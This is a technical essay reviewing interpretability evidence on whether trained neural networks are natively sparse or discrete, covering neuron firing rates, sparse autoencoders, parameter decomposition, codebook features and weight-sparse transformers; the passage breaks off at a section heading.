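To test whether a network is natively sparse, it is more direct to count the parts an intact network uses for each prediction than to permanently delete weights or layers. Deletion can't settle the question, because the network may use different parts for different inputs. One can count the neurons that fire, the active features, the connections between those features, or the pieces of the weight matrices that an input needs, and a network can be sparse by one of these measures and dense by another.

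### Neurons that fire

ReLU neurons are the easiest to count because a neuron that outputs exactly zero adds nothing to its layer's output. In a frozen test, deleting that neuron for that input doesn't change performance.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) reports how many neurons fire in T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Before training, about half of them fire on each token, because random weights produce positive and negative values equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% fire, or about 83 neurons, and individual layers range from 1.1% to 12.0%. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier, 6.3% fire after training.

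These averages could arise if a few neurons always fired and most never did, which would mean only that the model was too big. Li and colleagues checked for this in T5's first layer on about 410,000 tokens. Every neuron fired at least once, and 99% fired on more than 1% of tokens, but 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%. The set of active neurons therefore changes with the input.

Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons, but when Li and colleagues widened the MLPs, the number of active neurons rose even as the percentage fell. If 3% of 3,072 neurons fire in one model and 2% of 6,144 fire in another, the second looks sparser but uses about 123 neurons instead of 92. A falling percentage is therefore weak evidence that larger models compute with fewer parts.

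Counting active neurons also leaves out the computation needed to find them. Each T5 neuron's activation depends on all 768 numbers in the layer's input, so the layer normally uses all 2.4 million weights of its first matrix to find the 83 active neurons. It can then skip most of the second matrix and use only the about 64,000 weights that belong to those neurons.

### Sparse firing without structure in the data

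Image classifiers still fired sparsely when Li and colleagues trained them on data with little or no structure. The experiments tested whether sparsity reflects the data, since a photograph contains only a few of the things a network can recognise, so most of its detectors should be silent. With entirely random labels, fewer than 10% of neurons fired in every layer. The same was true when random pixels replaced the images. When the researchers combined random images with random labels and never repeated an example, there was nothing to learn. Some middle layers then became denser, with about 10% to 20% of neurons firing, but this was still far below the initial 50%.

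Li and colleagues suggest that the training process itself favours silence. A simple version of their argument considers a last layer that adds up output vectors vⱼ, each multiplied by its neuron's activation aⱼ. If the target is y and the loss is the squared error, then

L = ½‖Σ aⱼvⱼ − y‖²

∂L/∂aᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y, summed over j ≠ i

At the start of training the vectors are random, so the last two terms average to zero. The first term is positive for any active neuron, so lowering the neuron's activation reduces the loss on average. Training therefore lowers these activations, which mostly add noise while the output weights are random. This argument applies only at the start of training, but the measured percentages kept falling for some time before levelling off.

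Networks trained on pure noise also fire sparsely. These controls therefore undermine the inference that sparse firing means the computation is made of a few meaningful parts, though not the claim that few neurons fire.

### Models without exact zeros

Most current language models don't use a plain ReLU. The most common design, as *Prox* (2026) notes, is SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input x:

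MLP(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It turns −5 into about −0.03 rather than zero, so a neuron's output can be close to zero without being exactly zero.

| Model | Activation function | Neurons with nonzero output |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 2.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ReLU | 6.3% |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | Squared ReLU | 18% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 7.3% |
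| Language model, 1.5 billion parameters | ReLU | 5.2% |
| The same design | SiLU | Practically 100% |

The figures for squared ReLU come from *BitSparse* (2026), and those for the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *Stochastic activations* (2025). The last two rows show how much exact sparsity depends on the activation function. Some of the sparsity in the ReLU version may be unused capacity rather than native sparsity. A large fraction of the rows in one of its weight matrices had shrunk to nearly zero, which suggests that some neurons do almost nothing for any input.

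*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose activations have no exact zeros. The researchers deleted the smallest activations without changing the weights, then measured accuracy. They define critical sparsity as the largest share of activations that can be deleted while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy. Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They conclude that this kind of sparsity is a universal property of large language models.

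The percentages are much lower than in ReLU models. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion, critical sparsity for the neurons' outputs averaged 68%. It ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, to 83% on a test of physical common sense. Critical sparsity was substantially lower in an ordinary Llama model of the same size. With 68% deleted, a layer of 10,000 neurons still has 3,200 active, enough for a dense computation.

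A vector can lose many of its smallest entries without changing much, even if it has no sparse structure. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the smaller half carries only 7% of the vector's squared length, and the smallest 68% carries about 20%. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the MLP's input tolerated deletion about as well as the gate, even though only the gate has passed through an activation function. This suggests that part of what they measured is a general tolerance for losing small numbers. The neurons' outputs tolerated more deletion than either, which is better evidence that some neurons are effectively off.

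### How sparse features can fill a dense vector

Counting neurons may be the wrong way to measure sparsity. Under superposition, a network can use very few features for each input even though nearly all its activations and weights are nonzero.

Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and represents 100,000 features as random unit vectors. If 50 features are active, the stream is the sum of their vectors. Each coordinate is a sum of 50 small numbers, so almost none are zero. The active features are still easy to identify by taking the dot product of the stream with each feature's vector. Two random unit vectors in this space typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 in magnitude, so the result for an inactive feature is typically about √50/64 ≈ 0.11. For an active feature, it is close to 1, so a threshold of 0.6 would almost always separate the two.

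The weights look just as dense. A layer can write feature w whenever feature v is present by using the matrix wvᵀ. This is one simple operation, but all 16.8 million entries of the matrix are generally nonzero, and the sum of thousands of such matrices is also dense. A large model, like the pentagon network, could therefore fail every pruning test and still use few features per input.

The same flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because we would see a dense vector whether the network had sparse features in superposition or no sparse features at all.

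### Why a dictionary can't prove that features are sparse

Sparse autoencoders are used to find these directions, but they are built to return sparse descriptions. Many keep a fixed number of features for each token, often 32. The researcher chooses this number, so evidence that the network itself is sparse has to come from how well those features reproduce the activation.

A reasonably good reproduction is also weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems. If we pick the 32 directions that best match a vector of 512 random numbers from a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, their sum, suitably scaled, reproduces about 40% of the vector's squared length, although neither the vector nor the dictionary has any structure. A trained dictionary can do better because it can adapt to its data. In the extreme, it could act as a lookup table, with one entry for each training example, and reproduce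 every activation perfectly with a single active feature.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a control for such problems. The researchers trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to predict which tokens activated the feature. The scores for these predictions were often similar for trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes. They fell to about chance only when the researchers gave the Pythia model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that the same token no longer had a consistent representation.

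A likely reason is that the input text is already sparse. Each position holds one token out of about 50,000, the sparsest possible description. A random network scrambles the vectors but may preserve this structure, which a dictionary can then find. Heap and colleagues also consider that random layers may make activations sparser, and they do not determine which explanation is correct.

The random and trained models did have different kinds of features. In the random models, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The result shows that good interpretability scores are poor evidence that training produced the features. Given this difference, it doesn't count against sparse features in trained networks.

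Researchers can also randomise the dictionary instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with random baselines. If random directions work almost as well as trained ones, a good score can't show that a dictionary has found the directions the network uses. This would undermine the method more than the sparsity hypothesis, since the network might still use few directions.

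Barez and colleagues list as a known problem that retraining a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed can produce different features. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. A dictionary of 12 directions spaced around the circle could describe most points fairly well using the nearest direction. The same dictionary rotated by 15 degrees would do equally well, so no particular set of 12 features is the right one, even though the activations have a simple structure.

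Instability is mainly a problem for the method, though it is also weak evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If activations were sums of a few features from a fixed list, enough data would in principle determine the list, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Persistent differences between the lists learned from different seeds suggest either that training fails to find the true list or that the activations have some other structure, such as circles.

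### Connections between features

A network could have sparse features and still compute each one from hundreds of others. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in the MLPs of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. They trained one dictionary on an MLP's input and another on its output, each with 32 active features per token, and then measured how much each output feature changes when an input feature changes:

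Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output feature i)/∂(input feature j)

The full table of these slopes, the Jacobian, would have billions of entries for the largest model. All but 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them are zero for any given token, simply because the other features are off. The interesting question is how many of the 1,024 are also close to zero. Farnik and colleagues trained the dictionaries to make them so by adding a penalty to the usual reconstruction errors:

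training loss = input error + output error + (λ/32²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

At moderate values of λ, this removed most of the large slopes, and the dictionaries preserved the model's performance almost as well as ordinary ones.

Slopes describe the effects of small changes, but a flat slope rarely seems to hide a large effect from a bigger change. In a sample from the smallest model, 88% of the relationships between an input feature and an output feature were linear, and another 10% were linear apart from a threshold. In the 410-million-parameter model, where a typical active feature had a value of 2.5, the slope was accurate in 97.7% of cases at predicting the effect of lowering an input feature by 1.

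On their own, these results would have the same weakness as those from other dictionaries, because the penalty favours sparse connections. But Farnik and colleagues ran the same procedure on a randomised model. The trained model had sparser connections, and the penalty had a much larger effect on it. Since the penalty was the same in both cases, it can't explain the gap. Training seems to have given the MLPs a structure that can be described with few connections.

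This is better evidence for native sparsity than good dictionary scores, but it has limits. With ordinary dictionaries, the trained model was only somewhat sparser than the random one, so most of the sparsity appeared when the researchers searched for it. They also studied one MLP at a time, and the MLPs used an older design without gates. The measurements cover only the part of the activation that the dictionaries can represent.

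### Weight components

Parameter decomposition applies the idea to a network's weights. Researchers split the weights into components that add up to the originals and ask how few of these components each input needs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might be spread over many neurons and layers, but a single component could still store it. Deleting that component should not change the network's output when the input has nothing to do with the sky.

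They recovered the correct components in toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute the method needs by using rank-one components, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted it to transformers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

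Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces u_c v_cᵀ, plus a small remainder. For every token, a separate network assigns each piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then changes the matrix to

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on. One with an importance of 0 can be off, fully on or anything in between. The decomposition is trained to keep importances low and to match the original model's outputs for any values of m_c within these limits. Training uses both random values and values that an adversarial search picks to do as much damage as possible.

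The result has 9,972 pieces in use across 24 matrices. On an average token, only 205 of them (2.1%) have an importance above zero.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Share of its training after which the original had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

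The small number of pieces is not impressive by itself, because 24 made-up pieces, one for each matrix, would always be enough for one token, even in a random network. For any single input x, the rank-one matrix (Wx)xᵀ/‖x‖² gives exactly the same output as W. This is another lookup table, with a new set of pieces for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a similar case to explain why their pieces must still work when others are also on. If the made-up pieces for other inputs can also be on, they interfere and ruin the output.

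The choice of pieces might also carry information. The network that assigns the importances sees the original model's activations, and a choice of 205 pieces out of 9,972 can encode about 1,400 bits, while specifying the next token takes only about 16. The selection could therefore do some of the computing, as it can with masks on random networks. Turning the other pieces on at random makes this harder, because the model can't rely on their being off. The loss was lower with the other pieces turned on at random than with the important pieces alone, which suggests the model wasn't relying on the others being off.

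The number of pieces in use also changed little when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold. Each decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, by a slightly different count. In the same test on transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate a layer's computation, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The pieces of the weights therefore look less like a product of the researcher's settings than transcoder features do.

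Still, the method assumes part of what it would need to prove, since Bushnaq and colleagues "take for granted" that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. The experiment supports that assumption to the extent that few pieces are enough, but using the important pieces alone loses a substantial 0.23 nats. Comparing the result with a decomposition of a randomised model, as Farnik and colleagues did for connections, would help show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

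### What stays dense

All of these sparse descriptions leave something out. Part of the error comes from the method and should shrink with larger dictionaries or better training. Any error that remains is more of a problem for the sparsity hypothesis. The minimum error in OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-4 could be a dense part of the computation, or a structure, such as a circle, that a sum of a few fixed directions describes badly. It could also be noise that doesn't affect the model's output, but noise alone wouldn't explain why leaving out the error made GPT-4's predictions so much worse.

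Some features and components are active on nearly every token. These can be artefacts, and Farnik and colleagues note that dictionaries with a fixed number of active features sometimes encourage them, but two in the decomposed language model have a clear function. One helps form the queries in an attention layer and is important on 96.7% of tokens. The other helps form the keys, which are matched against queries to determine how much each position attends to other tokens, and is important on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, but deleting most of the others had very little effect.

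Looking at recent words is useful almost everywhere in a text, so it makes sense for this mechanism to be always on. It is an exception to the idea that every part of a network is specialised and rarely used, but it is consistent with native sparsity, because the few parts that matter for each input can include some that matter for every input.

If a trained network's computation depended on thousands of small contributions, that would conflict with the idea that the network is already sparse. The adversarial tests, which search for the most harmful way to turn down the supposedly unimportant pieces, give some sign of such dependence. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps, by which point the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original's.

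Superposition could produce this failure even in a sparse network. Suppose each of 9,767 unimportant pieces shifts some output by 0.001, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel when all the pieces are on, so turning them all off doesn't change the output. But if an adversary turns off only the pieces that shift it down, the output rises by about 4.9. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the inactive pieces are therefore "somewhat involved" in computing the output. They still consider a description that omits these pieces mostly faithful, because the harmful combinations are extremely rare unless someone searches for them.

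## Does a network that can run on discrete codes already compute with them?

A sparse autoencoder may describe a token with only 32 features, but the description is still continuous because each feature can have any strength. A discrete code is stricter because it is either on or off. If a trained language model could run on a few such codes, its internal state would be a short list of symbols, rather like the state of an ordinary computer program.

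Tamkin and colleagues used codebook features to make networks run on discrete codes, and the networks still predicted text fairly well. But the researchers retrained the networks with the codebooks in place, and the control experiments suggest that the retraining accounts for much of that performance.

### The codebook algorithm

A codebook is a list of vectors, usually 10,000 of them. Given an activation a, the algorithm compares it with every code cᵢ using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

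sim(a, cᵢ) = a·cᵢ / (‖a‖‖cᵢ‖)

The codebook then replaces the activation a with the sum of the k codes most similar to it. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and k is 1. The activation (3, 1) has cosine similarities of 0.95, 0.32 and −0.95 with these codes, so it becomes (1, 0). The activation (30, 10) also becomes (1, 0), because cosine similarity ignores length. If a network used the length of an activation to represent, say, confidence, the codebook would erase that information.

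Training through a codebook is awkward because the choice of codes is discrete. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the choice the same, so the gradient through it is zero and can't guide training. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the activation had passed through the codebook unchanged. Of the codes, only the chosen ones receive gradients.

Tamkin and colleagues added two losses together:

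total loss = cross-entropy + λ · MSE(codebook output, stop-gradient(a)), with λ = 1

MSE is the mean squared difference between the codebook's output and the activation it replaces. Without this term, the codes tended to grow and destabilize training. Because of the stop-gradient, the term moves the codes towards the activations and not the reverse. The rest of the network therefore learns to suit the codes through the cross-entropy.

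Each attention head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before it is added to the residual stream. Each MLP has one codebook on its output. The stream has no codebook, but if every head and MLP has one, the stream is the token's own vector plus the codes added so far. In the larger language models, Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on either the heads or the MLPs, so the other half of each layer could still write continuous values. Quantizing before the addition to the stream seems to make the constraint less harmful to performance. Qazi, Iosifidis and Zhang (2026), in *TRACE*, got higher accuracy from vision transformers this way than when they quantized after the addition.

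### What the codes cost

The largest experiment trained Pythia 410M (24 layers of 16 heads) with codebooks on about 490 million tokens of Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. The last column below gives the maximum information that one layer's codes can carry per token.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy | Bits per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% | – |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% | – |
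| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.68% | 1,456 |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.44% | about 8,900 |
| 410M, 100 codes per MLP | 3.03 | 42.47% | 804 |
| 410M, MLP output in 16 groups, 64 codes each | 2.57 | 48.46% | up to about 8,900 |

With eight codes per head, the loss rises by 0.33 nats, which makes the model about as good as an ordinary one with 160 million parameters. This comparison is unfavorable, and it is more direct than converting the loss to compute. The codebooks also add a lot of storage. Each head's output has 64 numbers, so 384 codebooks of 10,000 codes hold about 246 million numbers.

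Tamkin and colleagues summarize the usual loss of accuracy as less than 5%. Here accuracy drops by 3.8 percentage points, or 7.6% of the unconstrained model's correct predictions.

A bottleneck can harm a model much more than the drop in next-token accuracy would suggest. In a second experiment, a small transformer learned to imitate a machine with 100 numbered states, each of which leads to ten others with equal probability. The model reads each state as two digits and predicts one digit at a time. When every attention head and MLP was limited to a single code at a time, next-token accuracy fell only from 46.36% to 45.27%. But when the model generated its own sequences, the share of valid transitions fell from 96.77% to 63.65%.

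Next-token accuracy is a lenient measure here because even a perfect model has to guess which of ten states comes next. This guessing also limits how low the loss can go. With ten equally likely states, the minimum is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats per state, or about 1.15 nats per digit. The original model's loss of 1.179 is 0.03 above that minimum, and the codebook model's loss of 1.269 is 0.12 above it. The total loss rose by less than 8%, but the part that a model could reduce rose fourfold.

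### How much can the codes carry?

The channel capacity of a bottleneck is the largest number of bits it can pass on at each use. A codebook of size C that adds up k codes can produce as many different outputs as there are ways to choose k items from C, so its capacity is

log₂ (C choose k)

One code from 10,000 carries 13.3 bits. A set of eight codes carries 91 bits, so a layer with 16 heads can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per token. Identifying a token takes about 16 bits, so the heads in each of the 24 layers could in principle identify 91 tokens.

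The constraint is also milder than the summary's figure of a more than 100-fold reduction in an activation's information content suggests. That figure is correct if one codebook replaces a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each. But when every head has its own codebook, eight codes replace only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, so the reduction is about 11-fold.

At 1,456 bits per layer, the codes have ample capacity. A network could therefore use them as a rough but adequate approximation of something continuous, as a digital recording uses numbers to approximate sound.

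Slack can't be the whole explanation, though, because then the increase in loss would be close to zero. Going from 8 to 64 codes per head recovered 0.19 of the 0.33 nats, so the limit of eight codes was clearly hurting performance, even with enough capacity to specify 91 tokens.

The state machine shows why counting bits can mislead in this direction too. The correct prediction depends only on the current state and, halfway through the next state, on the digit already written. Specifying one of 100 states takes 6.6 bits, and specifying one of the 686 possible combinations of a state and a following digit takes 9.4. A single code carries 13.3 bits, which is more than enough for a perfect prediction, yet with one code over a third of the transitions were invalid. Reaching 91.53% valid transitions took 16 codes from a list of 20,000, or 184 bits, and 128 codes raised this to 95.82%.

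The difficulty must instead lie in getting four layers to compute the right code and use it, and in getting training to find weights that do this. A trained network also may not use all the capacity it has. In the single-code model, the first MLP used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, about one for each digit.

### Freezing the network

All these results come from retrained networks. Tamkin and colleagues also ran controls that come closer to a frozen test. In the table, the state-machine column gives valid transitions and the other two give next-token accuracy. All the codebooks are on attention heads. The researchers trained a one-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

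| What was trained | State machine | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, no codebooks | 96.77% | 59.27% | 50.52% |
| Whole network and codebooks | 96.39% | 57.91% | 46.16% |
| The same, from random weights | 52.35% | 55.67% | 38.53% |
| Codebooks only, with the original loss | 58.48% | 47.08% | 31.22% |
| Codebooks only, to copy the activations | 43.44% | 51.73% | 28.35% |

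On WikiText, the codebooks lower performance by 19.3 points when the rest of the network is frozen and by 4.4 points when it can change. Retraining removes about three-quarters of the drop on WikiText and nearly all of it on the state machine. We would expect this pattern if the network adapted to the codebooks. If the pretrained heads had already been producing a few on-off codes, a codebook should have been able to find them without changes to the other weights.

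Even the frozen network had some help, because training its codebooks adjusted about 246 million numbers to improve the predictions. The codes could therefore become more useful than the activations they replaced. Copying the activations is a purer test, and on WikiText it gave the lowest accuracy of all.

Starting from random weights was also much worse than starting from the pretrained model, by 7.6 points on WikiText. Pretraining teaches a model word meanings, grammar and facts, much of which sits in weights that the codebooks never touch, and this knowledge could account for the difference. An ordinary network trained from random weights on 490 million tokens would also be worse than one that had first seen hundreds of billions. Unless that gap is measured too, the 7.6 points show only that pretraining helps, not that it built anything like a code.

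On both language datasets, the network trained from random weights with codebooks in place outperformed the frozen one. This brief training helped more than all of the frozen network's pretraining, at least as far as these codebooks could use it.

### Was the frozen test fair?

That last qualification matters because the codebooks may have been badly fitted. Tamkin and colleagues note that they did not exhaustively tune the settings for each control. In the TinyStories column, codebooks trained to predict the next token reached 47.08%, while codebooks trained only to copy activations reached 51.73%. Training directly for prediction should have done at least as well at prediction. Because it did worse, there must have been better codes for the frozen network than the ones this training produced.

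Training settings can greatly affect how well codebooks perform. For the grouped MLP codebooks, a learning rate ten times higher for the codes gave 4% to 5% more accuracy. One gain of that size would not close a 15-point gap, but several might narrow it considerably.

The starting model for WikiText is also unclear. Tamkin and colleagues name both the original Pythia model and a version finetuned on Wikipedia as the base. If they froze the original, some of the gap comes from the model's lack of finetuning on Wikipedia rather than from the codes.

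A deeper problem is that a codebook discards the length of an activation, and its codes are either on or off. Suppose a head writes a single feature, with a strength that varies evenly between 0 and 2. The best fixed code has a strength of 1, and replacing the activation with it loses a quarter of the average squared length. The head would fail even though it is as sparse as possible. The frozen result is therefore better evidence against native discreteness than against native sparsity. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that graded features are a concern, and suggest that a network could represent them by turning on several codes or by using different codes for different levels. A network can learn to do either if it is retrained, but not if its weights are frozen.

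A frozen test could also succeed with the wrong codes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose MLPs keep only their eight most active neurons out of 8,192, so each MLP's output is a sum of eight vectors from a known list. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on one of these outputs, with the correct dictionary size and eight active features. It reproduced the output with an error of 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match in the dictionary was only 0.465. A transcoder, trained to imitate the MLP itself, did better, with an error of 1% and a similarity of 0.709.

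This is a reason for caution about codebooks that researchers fit to a frozen model only to describe it. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) presents one such method, which assigns each hidden state to the nearest entry in a learned list. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), tokens assigned to the same code shared a label more often than expected by chance. For example, the word "entertainment" got one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. This is a sensible way to sort hidden states, but it doesn't show that they fall into discrete groups, just as sorting people into small, medium and large doesn't show that their heights form three clusters.

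### Swapping codes

The best evidence that codes mean something comes from changing them. In the state-machine model with one code per component, Tamkin and colleagues found codes in the last three MLPs that fire on a particular state. These codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When they replaced the code for the current state with the code for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Swapping codes for a state plus the following digit worked even better.

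Changing a single MLP, or all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The model stores the state in several places, so the state code in any one layer is only part of the mechanism.

Similar edits worked on ordinary text. In a WikiText model with eight codes per head, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that stayed on through much of a passage and picked out some that seemed to track its topic. Before any edit, 7.5% of the model's outputs mentioned football. Turning on one football code in each of the relevant codebooks raised this to 47.5%, and replacing all eight codes in each with football codes raised it to 95%. The published version also reports that codes can steer the gender of pronouns.

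The topic test is lenient, since a word such as "goal" or "league" counts as football. But the state-machine swaps are hard to explain unless the codes carry the state, so they are good evidence that codes have causal effects in the codebook models.

Whether the original models contain the same codes is a separate question. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that with this method "we are interpreting a new network rather than the original one". The state-machine model with the neat codes makes invalid transitions over a third of the time. The version with 128 codes performs almost as well as the original, but they didn't do the swaps on that version.

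One could adapt the test to the original network by adding the difference between two state codes to the matching activation. If the original's predictions changed to match the new state in the same way, that would be evidence of shared structure. It wouldn't show that the original computes with discrete states, because adding continuous vectors to activations can steer ordinary models too.

The codes are also harder to interpret in larger models. Tamkin and colleagues could make sense of most codes in one-layer models, but the Stanford AI Lab post says that many codes in the 410M model appear uninterpretable at a glance. Discussing what the results imply about transformers, Tamkin and colleagues write that the computation "is or can be made sparse". The experiments provide quite good evidence that it can be made sparse, but little evidence that it already is.

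### A dictionary chosen before training

If a network can adapt to codes, perhaps the codes don't have to come from the network. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called the ParityTransformer from scratch with a sparse layer before every MLP. They fixed the directions in its dictionary before training.

A formula generates each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. The formula assigns each coordinate of the vector its own subset of the binary digits. The coordinate is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. A coordinate assigned the first and third digits is positive because both are ones, while a coordinate assigned only the first digit is negative. Every coordinate has magnitude 1/√d, where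 d is the width of the residual stream.

A construction from the theory of error-correcting codes determines which digits each coordinate depends on. It guarantees that any two distinct unit-length directions have a dot product of at most 2/√d + 1/d in magnitude. For d = 2,048, this bound is about 0.045, so the directions barely interfere. The formula is used for speed, because learned dictionaries at every layer take up a lot of memory, while the chip can compute these directions on demand.

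The 1.3-billion-parameter model searches for active features in two stages. The layer first keeps the 16 highest-scoring coordinates of the stream. It then scores only those of the about 32,000 hashed features that are linked to these 16 coordinates, and keeps the best 32. The MLP receives a weighted sum of the resulting 48 features, rescaled to the length of the original vector.

The weights in that sum are real numbers, positive or negative, so the ParityTransformer is sparse but not discrete. The choice of features can carry at most about 490 bits, and the 48 weights, at 16 bits each, can carry another 768. The weights could therefore carry more of the information than the choice of features does, and a list of the active features would leave that information out.

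The ParityTransformer takes much more compute to train than an ordinary model. The 1.3-billion-parameter version was trained on 20 billion tokens, while an ordinary model reached about the same loss with 3 billion. The ParityTransformer also took 1.2 times as long to process each token, so it needed about 8 times as much compute in total. For a model with about 200 million parameters, the same calculation gives a factor of about 14. Mack and colleagues see no obvious ceiling on capabilities, but they matched the losses by stopping the ordinary models early. Under the plain power law, an eightfold difference in compute corresponds to roughly 0.33 nats at this loss, which is at least as large as the penalty for eight codes per head.

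In return, Mack and colleagues get features that the model certainly uses. They write that there is "no hidden channel" through which anything else could influence an MLP, because each MLP receives only the sparse code. This holds for the MLPs, but attention still receives the full stream. They also tried putting the same layer before attention and found the results qualitatively harder to interpret.

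The bottlenecked model seems to have practical benefits over an ordinary model with sparse autoencoders, though not on every measure. On three standard tests, such as predicting the right pronoun, flipping its answer took fewer feature edits. Steering it towards a chosen concept also worked somewhat better, but its best average score was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.18 for the ordinary model. However, descriptions of its features were less accurate, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder.

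The ParityTransformer bears on the question of native codes mainly because it works at all. Mack and colleagues started from the hypothesis that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions would do. The formula that generates the directions doesn't take language into account, so feature 5 has no meaning until training gives it one. A network that can learn to use an arbitrary dictionary of directions can presumably learn to use a different one just as well. So when a network trained under a sparse bottleneck performs well, we learn very little about which features an unconstrained network would have used.

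### Codes that constrain very little

Much larger language models now use codebooks without losing performance. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The model averages the hidden states of every four tokens into a "concept" and predicts the next concept using 32 codebooks of 128 codes each. Its final loss in the first stage of training was 0.091 nats lower than that of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary model trained on the same data.

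It would be easy to cite this as proof that language models run happily on discrete codes. If the model had to choose one code from each codebook, a concept would carry 32 × 7 = 224 bits, a very tight limit for a model of that size. But it doesn't choose. It takes a weighted average of all 128 codes in each codebook, and the weights can vary continuously:

predicted segment = Σ πₙeₙ, where the weights πₙ are positive and add up to 1

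The codes serve more as reference points than as a bottleneck. Each code eₙ has 128 dimensions, so an average of 128 of them can vary in almost every direction. The model then adds the predicted concept to each token's ordinary hidden state, which has not passed through a codebook.

The lower loss is also partly due to the model's size, which is about a quarter more parameters than OLMo-3-7B. In a shorter comparison over 200 billion tokens, the model used 15% less computation than an ordinary model of equal size and came close to the same loss, which is a good result for efficiency but doesn't test discreteness.

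An earlier and smaller version, described in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), shows what the codes themselves contribute. The paper compares it with ContextLM, which also works on groups of tokens but has no codebooks. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model appeared without any codes. With a GPT-2 design of 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity on web text was 14.99 for the ordinary model, 14.60 for ContextLM and 14.40 with codebooks. With Pythia 410M, the figures on its training distribution were 8.88, 8.67 and 8.70.

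## When training makes a network sparse, what does that say about dense networks?

The ParityTransformer passes sparse activations to its MLPs, but its learned weights are dense. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the weights instead, training transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A person can follow some of the circuits in these models from start to finish. But the models need far too much compute to replace ordinary ones, so much of their value depends on what we can learn from them about dense networks.

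### Training with few nonzero weights

After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They keep the same share of entries in every matrix, starting at 100% and falling to the target over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimiser still updates every weight, and an update may make it large enough to be kept.

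They also kept only one activation in four at most points in the network. The only part of the model that stayed dense was a table that adjusts each prediction according to the latest token alone. Without it, the sparse weights would have had to store which tokens often follow which.

Leo Gao explains the appeal of the method in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. In a dense network with superposition, overlapping features create "interference weights", which are connections between unrelated features. If we treat the neurons and residual stream entries of a weight-sparse network as its features, the connections between them are certain to be few.

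### Finding the circuit for a task

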